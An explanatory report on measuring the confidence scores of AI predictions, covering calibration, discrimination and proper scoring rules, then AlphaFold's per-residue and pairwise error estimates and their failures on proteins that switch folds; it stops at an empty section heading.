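# Calibrated uncertainty in AI predictions: how a model can show which outputs, and which parts of them, to trust

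## What a useful confidence score has to do

A confidence score is a number that a predictive system attaches to all or part of an output to indicate how likely it is to be right, or how close to right it is. Examples include a 30% chance of rain and the score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid in a protein. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for testing such scores, starting with a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted them for image classifiers, medical models and language models.

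When AlphaFold was publicly released in July 2021, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) asked in *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale*, "Can the model identify the parts of its prediction likely to be reliable?" Software can use their per-residue scores to colour a predicted protein blue where confidence is high and orange where it is low, so a biologist can see which stretches to build an experiment on. They advised against interpreting the predicted shape where the score is below 50, except as a hint that the region may have no fixed shape.

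A paragraph from a chatbot has no colour coding to show which statements to trust. Someone who asks about a minor eighteenth-century composer may get six true statements and two invented ones, all written with the same confidence. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each possible next token a probability, but a reader wants the probability that a statement is true.

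### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that a share q of the outputs it gives probability q are right. Calibration is a property of a set of outputs. A single answer scored at 70% is either right or wrong, so the score is off by 0.3 or 0.7. But if seven of ten such answers are right, the set is calibrated.

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which has the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Since few scores are exactly equal, analysts group them into bins, such as 60 to 70% and 70 to 80%, and plot one point per bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average absolute gap between each bin's mean score and its share of right answers,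 weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

Suppose that a system has answered 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and that three forecasters each attach a probability to every answer.

- Forecaster A says 70% every time.
- Forecaster B says 95% on 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 32.5% on the other 400, of which 130 are right.
- Forecaster C says 95% every time.

A's reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0. B's has two points, both on the diagonal, and its ECE is also 0. C's only point is far below the diagonal, at 95% stated and 70% observed, which gives an ECE of 0.25. ECE rates A and B as equally good, although A's scores give no reason to prefer any answer to any other. The first of the seven faults of ECE that Lane (2025) lists in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* is that anyone who knows the overall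 success rate can get a perfect value by repeating it, without examining any cases.

### Discrimination

A lacks discrimination, which is a score's ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. Meteorologists call much the same thing resolution, and psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold moves from high to low. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

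A and C each give all their answers the same score, so every comparison is a tie and both have an AUROC of 0.5. For B, 570 of the 700 right answers and only 30 of the 300 wrong ones are in the 95% group. A randomly drawn right answer therefore outscores a randomly drawn wrong one with probability (570/700) × (270/300), or about 0.733. The two tie with probability 0.249, and ties count as half, so B's AUROC is about 0.86.

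The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The participant's AUROC is 1, the maximum, even though every response given 99% is wrong. They conclude that a user needs both calibration and discrimination, because people misread poorly calibrated scores, and scores with zero discrimination don't help them tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

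*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the opposite point about language models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Cacioli judges Model B's confidence far more useful, despite its worse ECE, because it shows a user "which specific answers to trust", something calibration alone cannot do.

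### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The measure Brier proposed is sensitive to both properties. Code each outcome as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the answers. Lower is better. The result splits exactly into three parts, following a scheme that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

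Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the success rates observed at those probabilities. Resolution is the average squared difference between those success rates and the overall success rate, so it grows as the forecaster sorts answers into groups whose success rates differ more. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall success rate.

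| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% always | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B: 95% or 32.5% | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| C: 95% always | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.273 |

The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an answer is right with probability q and announces p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

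Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. The logarithmic score, the other widely used strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a single wrong forecast at 100% makes the average penalty infinite.

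*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case of this. It compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from several centres, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had an infinite logarithmic score. Its Brier score was 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a forecast from Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecast was well calibrated, with miscalibration of 0.007 against Dublin's 0.034, but it was worse at telling flare days from quiet ones, with resolution of 0.035 against 0.052. With the miscalibration removed from both, the Dublin forecast scores better, at 0.159 against 0.176. Which forecast is better therefore depends on whether anyone will correct the probabilities before using them. Servajean and Servajean's participant is an extreme case of how much correction can help. On our 1,000 answers, the 100%-or-99% scores would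 get a Brier score of 0.294, worse than forecaster C's, and relabelling 99% as 0% would reduce it to zero.

A language model's Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. Two weather services forecast the same rain, so the uncertainty term is the same for both. A language model usually rates its own answers, so a model that answers more questions correctly has a different uncertainty term before it expresses any confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly and scored 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the success rate, would have scored about 0.143 for the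 model and about 0.208 for the volunteer. The model's confidence ratings improved on that constant by 0.04 and the volunteer's by 0.10, so much of the model's good score came from being right more often.

### Why ECE is a shaky yardstick

ECE remains very common in machine-learning papers, so its weaknesses matter to anyone reading a claim that a model is "well calibrated". One weakness is that the score depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster assigns 65% confidence to 500 answers, of which 400 are right, and 75% to another 500, of which 300 are right. The forecaster is more confident about the less accurate group. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall into different bins, each 15 percentage points off, and the ECE is 0.15. With five bins, both groups fall between 60 and 80%, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0, a perfect score.

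Reliability diagrams of real data can also depend heavily on the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins. They propose isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data, requiring only that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

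Chance also pushes the number up. A bin of 100 answers, each with a true 70% chance of being right, will quite ordinarily contain 65 or 75 right ones, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, bad luck in one bin never offsets bad luck in another. *V-ECE*, a 2026 paper on estimating calibration errors, accordingly notes that *V-ECE* (2026)

Binned ECE is inflated, coming out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. This inflation shrinks as the test set grows, so ECE values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. The paper's proposed estimator avoids the inflation.

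The worst consequence comes when researchers treat a low ECE as the goal. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines a 2022 study that judged several ways of recalibrating image classifiers by a calibration error alone. Recalibrating means adjusting a finished model's scores with labelled examples. The winning method replaced all the scores in a bin with one value. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut miscalibration to a seventh of its original level. But it also erased the differences between scores within each bin, so the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a harder set with a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The 2022 study did not reveal this damage because it reported neither accuracy nor a proper score.

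### Scores for whole outputs and scores for elements

Accuracy on a benchmark is an average over many cases, but someone using a single output usually wants to know how reliable that output is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who cares about the reliability of her own test result, not the test's average reliability. A score for each output meets that need when the output is a single diagnosis or answer.

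Many outputs have parts that can differ in quality. This report calls the smallest part that gets its own score an element, such as a residue in a protein, a grid point on a weather map, or a claim in a paragraph. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, argued that predictions need a confidence measure that is both well calibrated and "sequence-resolved", because a long chain typically has compact regions the model predicts well and loose linkers it does not. AlphaFold can also produce one score for the whole chain, which helps in choosing among thousands of proteins but not in finding the poorly predicted stretch within one.

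Scores for individual claims and a score for the whole answer cannot replace each other. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because the model has confused two people with the same name, that chance can be as high as 95%. If they never occur together, it can be as low as 50%. The ten claim scores don't show which of these cases applies. A whole-answer score of 60% is a fair warning that something may be wrong, but the reader has to check all ten claims to find it.

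Element scores are also harder to test. An experiment that determines a protein's structure gives a position for each residue it resolves, which can be compared with the predicted one. For prose, someone must first divide the text into claims and then check whether each is true.

### Uncertainty in the world and ignorance in the model

A score of 50% can reflect either chance or missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer even odds, as they would for the coin. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would let them predict the toss. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic.

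The difference matters to someone deciding what to do next, because looking something up can settle the meaning of a word but not the toss of a fair coin. The measures above don't capture this difference. Brier score, ECE and AUROC use only confidence scores and outcomes, so a 50% that reflects ignorance counts the same as a 50% that reflects chance.

Researchers disagree about how cleanly epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which an event is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under one definition, because the two models disagree completely, but close to zero under another, because only two models remain. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice.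 The same paper cites experiments in which they had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual description of epistemic uncertainty, as whatever more data would remove, leaves out a class of cases. In these cases, the uncertainty involves no chance and remains however much data the model gets of the kind it will meet in use, yet a single observation of a different kind removes it.

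Conversation further blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The question "When did the war end?" has no single answer until the user specifies which war, so the uncertainty looks irreducible within that one exchange. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask which war the user means. The answer may resolve uncertainty that more training could not. If the first reply had carried only a 50% confidence score, the user could not have told from it that the question was ambiguous.

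## How protein structure models score each part of a prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, contributes a few atoms to the chain's backbone and has a side chain that branches off it. Structural biologists usually locate a residue by one backbone atom, the alpha carbon, and measure distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

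AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts the position of every non-hydrogen atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence. It also outputs two kinds of error estimate. The first, pLDDT, covers the structure around each residue, and the second, predicted aligned error (PAE), covers the relative position of each pair of residues. To build both, the developers ran the model on proteins with known structures, measured its errors, and trained small parts of the network to predict those errors.

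### pLDDT: accuracy around one residue

The name stands for "predicted local distance difference test". The test itself, LDDT, compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. Cazals and Sarti (2026), in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, define it by how many short distances between atoms the prediction preserves. AlphaFold 2 uses a version based on alpha carbons, which works like this for a single residue:

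1. In the experimental structure, find every other alpha carbon within 15 Å of the residue's own.
2. Measure the same distances in the predicted structure.
3. Work out what share of them agree with the experiment to within 0.5 Å, then to within 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a residue has 20 such neighbours. The prediction gets 8 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 12 to within 1 Å, 17 to within 2 Å and 19 to within 4 Å. The residue's LDDT is the average of those shares (40, 60, 85 and 95%), which is 70. The test doesn't require superimposing the two whole structures, so a mistake at the far end of the chain does not lower the score of a residue whose own surroundings are right.

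A new protein has no experimental structure to compare with, so AlphaFold 2 has to estimate the LDDT score of each residue. By the end of its calculation, the network has produced a list of 384 numbers for each residue. A small network called a confidence head turns each list into 50 probabilities, one for each two-point range of LDDT between 0 and 100. The pLDDT is the expected value of that distribution, calculated by multiplying the midpoint of each range by its probability and adding the results.

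To train the head, the developers calculated the actual LDDT of each residue in proteins with known structures. They penalized the head's predictions using the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the head does best when its probabilities match how often similar residues fall into each range. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical study of AI in science, describes the head as a part of the network that "learns to predict error rather than generate new structure". *SimpleFold* (2025), a later structure predictor, trained its folding model first, froze it, and then trained a confidence module on its output, again with 50 ranges.

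A pLDDT of 80 is an expected accuracy of 80 on the LDDT scale, though it is easy to misread as an 80% chance that the residue is right. This slightly changes the meaning of calibration, which here requires residues that score 80 to have an actual LDDT of 80 on average. Because pLDDT is a single number, it also doesn't show how the possible LDDT values are distributed. A residue with a 50% chance of an LDDT between 90 and 92 and a 50% chance of one between 50 and 52 has a pLDDT of 71, and so does a residue whose LDDT is certain to be between 70 and 72.

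A protein structure model's confidence scores can be informative before its predictions are accurate. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and tracked its confidence score, pLDDT, during training. pLDDT correlated well with actual accuracy early on, when the predictions were still poor. The scores were too high at first, then too low, and gradually converged on accurate values.

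### PAE: where the parts sit relative to each other

Many proteins consist of several domains, compact units joined by flexible linkers. In a protein with two domains of 140 residues each, joined by a linker of 20, AlphaFold 2 may predict the shape of each domain almost perfectly while having very little information about the angle between them. Every residue in both domains could then have a pLDDT above 90, because nearly all of its neighbours within 15 Å belong to its own domain. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) guide *pLDDT* warns that high scores in all domains do not mean that the model has placed them correctly relative to each other.

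PAE estimates the error in one residue's position relative to another. To calculate the aligned error for residues *i* and *j* in a protein with a known structure, the whole prediction is moved so that three backbone atoms of residue *i* lie on top of their experimental positions. The aligned error is then the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of residue *j*'s alpha carbon. *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (Dunbrack, 2025) explains how AlphaFold estimates this distance for a new protein. For every pair of residues, the network outputs probabilities for 64 distance ranges, each 0.5 Å wide, with the last also including everything beyond 32 Å. The PAE is the expected value, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, as for pLDDT.

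In the imaginary protein, aligning on residue 40 might give a PAE of 1 Å for residue 90, in the same domain, and 20 Å for residue 250, in the other. A plot of all 300 × 300 values would show two squares of low error along the diagonal, one per domain, and high error in the areas that pair one domain with the other. The pattern is clear enough for software to identify the domains from it. *AlphaFold Error Estimates* (Goddard, 2022) shows the molecular viewer ChimeraX doing this for a mouse insulin receptor, using only the PAE plot.

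The plot can be asymmetric. If residue *i* is in a flexible tail and residue *j* is in a rigid domain, aligning on *i* gives a different error from aligning on *j*, because a small rotation at the point of alignment moves distant atoms a long way.

### ipTM: one number for an interface

Biologists often want to know whether AlphaFold has put two protein chains together correctly. The score for this, ipTM, condenses the aligned-error probabilities between the chains into a number from 0 to 1. It borrows its formula from the TM-score, an older measure of how closely two whole structures match. A residue displaced by a distance *d* contributes

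1 / (1 + (*d*/*d*₀)²)

to the TM-score, and the score is the average contribution. A perfectly placed residue contributes 1, a residue displaced by exactly *d*₀ contributes 0.5, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. The scale *d*₀ grows with the number of residues *L*, as 1.24 × ∛(*L* − 15) − 1.8, which comes to about 8 Å for 500 residues.

The calculation of ipTM for chains A and B has three steps:

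1. For a residue *i* in A and a residue *j* in B, take the 64 probabilities for their aligned error and calculate the expected contribution.
2. Average this over every residue *j* in B. The result estimates how well the whole of B would match its true position if A and its true structure were aligned on residue *i*.
3. Find the residue *i* that gives the highest average. Repeat with A and B exchanged, and keep the larger of the two results.

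Step 1 uses the full set of probabilities because the PAE alone would lose information. If *d*₀ is 8 Å, a pair of residues with a 50% chance of an error near 2 Å and a 50% chance of one near 30 Å has a PAE of 16 Å. Its expected contribution is about 0.5, because the pair may well be nearly right. A pair that is certain to be 16 Å off has the same PAE but contributes only 0.2.

Because step 2 averages over whole chains, disordered regions can lower ipTM even when the predicted interface stays the same. Dunbrack demonstrates this with KRAS and RAF1, two human proteins that bind each other. With only the folded parts as input, ipTM was 0.9. Adding a disordered tail to RAF1 alone did not change the score, because a residue in RAF1's interface still had low expected errors to every residue of KRAS. But with 120 disordered residues on each chain, ipTM fell to 0.59. The best residue to align on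 now had values of about 0.9 with the folded 59% of KRAS and about 0.2 with the disordered 41%. The weighted average, 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2, is 0.61, close to AlphaFold's output. Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, averages only over pairs whose PAE is below a cut-off and adjusts *d*₀ to match, which raises the score to 0.8.

Programs also differ in what they report as ipTM. Dunbrack (2026), in *Rēs ipSAE adhūc loquuntur*, notes that AlphaFold 3 gives only the larger of the two directional values, while Boltz-2, a comparable program, gives both. Neither program's ipTM is the probability that two proteins bind, but researchers can use it to estimate that probability if they have enough examples of pairs that bind and pairs that don't.

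### Why AlphaFold 3 needed a rehearsal

AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024), extends prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It places atoms with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random positions and removes the randomness over many steps.

This change made confidence scores more important. AlphaFold 2 tended to draw disordered regions as long, loose ribbons that a biologist could easily recognize. A diffusion model produces crisp local structure even when it has little information about where the atoms belong. According to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, a walkthrough of the program's design, the switch to diffusion at first made all regions look equally trustworthy. Abramson and colleagues call the invented structure hallucination. They reduced it by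 adding predictions from an AlphaFold 2 variant to the training data, so that the new model would imitate the loose ribbons. Some hallucination remains, but the confidence head typically gives those regions very low scores.

The change also removed the errors that the head had been learning from. At each training step, AlphaFold 2 built a complete structure, which the developers could compare with the known one. A diffusion model doesn't build a complete structure during training. Instead, the developers displace the atoms of a known structure at random and train the network to recover their original positions in a single step. Errors from that step are a poor guide to errors in real use, because the network starts from a blurred version of the right answer, which it doesn't have when it predicts the structure of a user's protein.

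Abramson and colleagues therefore had the model run a shortened version of the whole process during training, from random positions to finished structure, which they call a mini-rollout. It takes about 20 steps, according to *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025). The configuration that the AlQuraishi Laboratory (2026) published for OpenFold 3, an open reimplementation, sets 20 steps for the mini-rollout and 200 for a full one. The structure from a mini-rollout is rough, but it has the kind of errors the head needs to learn to predict. Abramson and colleagues compare it with the known structure, calculate the actual LDDT and aligned errors, and train the head on those. They also block the head's training signal from reaching the rest of the network, so that training the head does not change how the model generates structures.

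How often this rehearsal happens seems to matter. AlphaFold 3 runs one at every training step. *NeuralPLexer3* (2024) describes a similar program that ran one at every tenth step, and attributes the insensitivity of the program's confidence scores partly to too little training.

AlphaFold 3 calculates pLDDT for each atom, because small molecules have no residues. In Abramson and colleagues' standard set-up, the program generates 25 candidate structures and returns the one with the highest confidence score. For antibodies bound to their targets, the accuracy of the selected structure kept improving as the number of random starting points rose from 5 to 1,000. Adding candidates helps only if the better ones tend to score higher, so this improvement is evidence of discrimination.

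In one complex, PDB entry 7T82, the pairs of chains with low PAE between them had interfaces that scored above 0.7 on DockQ, a 0-to-1 measure of interface accuracy. The pairs with the highest PAE scored near 0. A user could have told from the PAE plot which predicted contacts to ignore.

### The 2021 calibration test

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2's pLDDT against structures that entered the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, after the training data's cut-off date of 30 April 2018. The test covered 10,215 chains with 2,756,569 residues. The correlation between pLDDT and actual LDDT was 0.73, and the best-fitting straight line was

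actual LDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

On this line, pLDDT scores of 90, 70 and 50 correspond to actual LDDT scores of 88.9, 69.6 and 50.3, so pLDDT was very close to calibrated on average. The correlation of 0.73 is closer to a measure of discrimination, and it is less impressive. Its square is 0.53, so pLDDT accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy between residues. Jumper and colleagues got similar results for averages over whole chains, with a correlation of 0.76 across 10,795 chains and a fitted line within 1.5 points of the diagonal.

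The test chains were newer than the training data but may still have resembled it. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues filtered out near-duplicates within the test set, but not chains that resembled proteins in the training set. Abramson and colleagues likewise applied no similarity filter when they checked AlphaFold 3's confidence scores. These tests support the scores for the sorts of protein whose structures laboratories regularly solve. They provide much less evidence for the scores in unusual cases, such as proteins that switch between two folds or the effects of a single mutation.

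AlphaFold's developers divide pLDDT into four bands:

- **Above 90 (very high):** the backbone is usually accurate, and so are most side chains. In the developers' test, the side chain's rotation about the bond that joins it to the backbone was right about 80% of the time.
- **70 to 90 (confident):** the backbone is generally right, but some side chains point the wrong way.
- **50 to 70 (low):** the prediction needs caution.
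- **Below 50 (very low):** the region probably has no fixed shape on its own.

When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on nearly every human protein, 35.7% of all human residues scored above 90 and another 22.3% scored between 70 and 90. About 34.5% scored below 70, and the remaining 7.5% had no prediction, mostly because they belonged to very long proteins.

Many of the low-scoring regions are probably disordered in the real protein. An earlier study estimated that 37 to 50% of human residues are disordered. On a standard benchmark for detecting disorder, low pLDDT separated disordered residues from ordered ones with an AUROC of 0.897, competitive with the best specialized program of the time, although nobody had trained it for that purpose. But a region can also score low because AlphaFold lacked the information to predict its shape, or because it takes a definite shape only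 when bound to another protein. A biologist therefore cannot tell from pLDDT alone whether an experiment would find a variable region or a definite shape that the model failed to predict.

### Comparison with crystals

LDDT is convenient for training, but a biologist designing a drug wants to know how many ångströms off a given atom might be. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) provides such figures. The study started from 215 protein crystal structures deposited over six months from December 2021 and used the 102 with the best data for most analyses. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal and calculate a map of where its electrons are, then build an atomic model to fit the map. Terwilliger and colleagues calculated their maps without using the deposited models, so the maps gave independent evidence of which was right when a model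 and a prediction disagreed.

To learn how much disagreement is normal, they also compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which the same protein had crystallized in two different arrangements. The table gives the error in alpha-carbon position, with these pairs in the last row.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
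| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors rise steadily as pLDDT falls, as they should. But one residue in ten in the top band, above 90, was off by more than 2 Å, twice the rate for repeated crystals. Most errors are small but a few are very large, so a typical error is a poor guide to the worst ones. Because 86% of residues scored above 90, the top band contained roughly two thirds of all the errors over 2 Å. The figures for the lower bands are less certain, since only 2% of residues scored between 70 and 80 and another 2% below 70.

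Part of the 10% comes from wrong angles between domains, which pLDDT does not measure. Terwilliger and colleagues laid each whole prediction over the deposited structure, so if a perfectly shaped domain is at the wrong angle, every residue in it counts as an error. Their analysis suggests that this matters a good deal. The median deviation over a whole structure was 1.0 Å for predictions and 0.6 Å for pairs of crystals. When they smoothly bent one structure to fit the other, which removes long-range distortion but keeps local differences, both medians fell to 0.4 Å.

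Errors in the side chains are harder to excuse. Terwilliger and colleagues grafted each predicted side chain onto the deposited backbone, so that misplaced domains could not affect the comparison, and left out residues with a pLDDT below 70. Of the remaining side chains, 20% had a different position from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. When repeated crystals were compared with each other, the figures were 6% and 2%. The method for finding clear conflicts misses some, so the true error rate lies between 7% and 20%.

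Predictions were no more accurate for the residues that biologists care about most. Of 733 residues that the original publications mentioned by name, 53 were incompatible with the data, again 7%.

All of this is consistent with the 2021 test. DeepMind's own figures implied that about 7% of side chains above pLDDT 90 and about 30% of those between 70 and 90 would have a badly wrong angle. The scores reflected average accuracy correctly, but the label "very high confidence" suggests greater accuracy than those figures support. An error of 1 Å hardly matters when tracing the evolutionary relationship between two proteins, but it may determine the result when fitting a drug molecule into a pocket.

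### What makes these scores possible

pLDDT and PAE depend on three features of the problem. The elements are fixed in advance: the amino acid sequence determines the list of residues, and each predicted residue has one counterpart in the experimental structure. (Complexes with several identical chains are a small exception, because AlphaFold 3's developers first have to match up the copies.) There is also an agreed measure of error that a computer can calculate without a human judge. And there are many solved structures. AlphaFold 2's training drew on about 132,000 of them, according to Ahdritz and colleagues, and the PDB now holds about 230,000. Each one supplies a label for every residue it resolves, an average of 270 per chain in the 2021 test.

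The method transfers easily to other fields where the same conditions hold. *Orb-v3* (2025) describes a family of models that predict the forces on atoms in simulated materials and molecules. Its developers used the pLDDT method to score each atom, defining error as the difference between the predicted and reference force. A confidence head predicts which range each atom's error falls in, and its predictions correlated well with the actual errors on samples from three datasets. Other fields lack the data. For example, Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the PDB, little more than a hundredth of the number of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 had.

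Rathkopf concludes more broadly that scientists can build reliable workflows around error-prone generative models only in fields they already know a good deal about. For a confidence head, that knowledge can be fairly modest. AlphaFold's developers needed a large collection of correct structures, which took experimenters decades to produce, and a rule for measuring how far a prediction was from the correct structure. They didn't need to explain why AlphaFold gets particular loops wrong.

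## Where protein confidence scores mislead

AlphaFold's confidence scores are trained to estimate how far a prediction lies from one experimental structure of the same protein. Even these estimates can be wrong. In Terwilliger and colleagues' comparison with crystal structures, one in ten residues with a pLDDT (the per-residue confidence score) above 90 was more than 2 Å out of place. Biologists make larger errors when they use the scores to answer other questions, such as whether the protein has other shapes, what a mutation does to it or how tightly it binds its target.

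### Proteins with more than one shape

RfaH is a protein that helps bacteria control how they copy their genes. One end of it is a bundle of helices until the protein attaches to the gene-copying machinery, and then refolds into a sheet of flat strands. Both shapes are correct, but the confidence score pLDDT estimates agreement with only one structure, so it cannot show that a second exists. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, estimate that perhaps 4 to 5% of all proteins switch folds like this.

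Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested how often AlphaFold finds both folds of 92 fold switchers. Both structures of each protein were already in the PDB, and probably in the training data too. The team generated more than 280,000 models with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and with AlphaFold 3, including methods that alter the program's input to produce a second fold. A protein counted as a success if at least one model resembled each fold in the region that switches. Even by this generous standard, they succeeded with only 32 of the 92 proteins (35%). AlphaFold 3 alone succeeded with seven. For seven further proteins outside the training data, another 280,000 or so models produced one success.

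The wrong models tended to have higher confidence scores, which makes a missed shape more harmful. One of the methods, AF-cluster, runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of related sequences. About 30% of its models matched neither known fold, and among its most confident models the share was nearly 70%. It produced the less common fold for 18 proteins, but only seven of them still had such a model after filtering for high confidence. Some of the unmatched models could be real shapes that nobody has observed, though Chakravarty and colleagues found no experimental evidence of that. They also used AlphaFold 2 to rate both experimental folds of 76 proteins. It rated the more stable fold higher half the time, no better than chance.

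Some of AlphaFold's confidence in second folds seems to come from their presence in its training data. In *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network that other researchers had retrained on fewer structures. Its training set lacked the second fold of seven of the eight proteins tested. CFold generated 1,300 to 4,400 models per protein but predicted only one of the seven missing folds both accurately and confidently. For one engineered protein, a shape that matched no experimental structure scored 0.82 on CFold's 0-to-1 version of pLDDT, while a correct model scored 0.70.

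Smaller movements also lead to wrong predictions. Cereblon helps the cell mark other proteins for destruction, and drugs such as lenalidomide work by binding to it. It is open when unbound and closes around a drug. Abramson and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form whether or not the input contains a drug.

Running the program again with different random seeds does not solve the problem. Abramson and colleagues warn that the results do not approximate the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. A new seed changes the diffusion model's random starting positions, but every run uses the same protein sequence and normally the same alignment, a collection of related sequences from other organisms. The network uses these to estimate which residues lie close together, then places the atoms to fit. Lee and Porter explain that one estimate can produce two shapes if the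 distances between their residues are similar. The two folds of a fold switcher often need very different estimates, so a new seed rarely produces the other fold.

The proportions of models in each shape are unreliable as well. In solution, the share of time a protein spends in each shape depends on the shapes' energies, but AlphaFold's developers trained it to reproduce individual deposited structures. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of PimA, a bacterial enzyme with two stable states and two intermediate ones that coexist in solution. AF-cluster varies both the alignment and the seed, yet of its roughly 1,400 models of PimA, 47% resembled one stable state, 0.2% resembled the other, and none resembled the intermediates. The rest matched nothing known, but most of those had an average pLDDT below 70, so in this case the low scores were a useful warning.

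### Sequences unlike the training data

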